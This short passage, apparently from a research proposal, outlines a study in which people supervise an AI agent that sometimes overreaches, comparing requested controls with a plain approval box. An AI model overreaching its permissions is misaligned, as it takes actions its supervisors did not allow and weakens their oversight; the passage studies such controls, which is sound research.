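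A further step would test whether the controls people request work well. People would supervise an agent that sometimes overreaches, using either the controls they had requested or ones they hadn't. If they blocked just as many overreaches with a plain approval box as with a more original control, their lack of imagination would do little harm.
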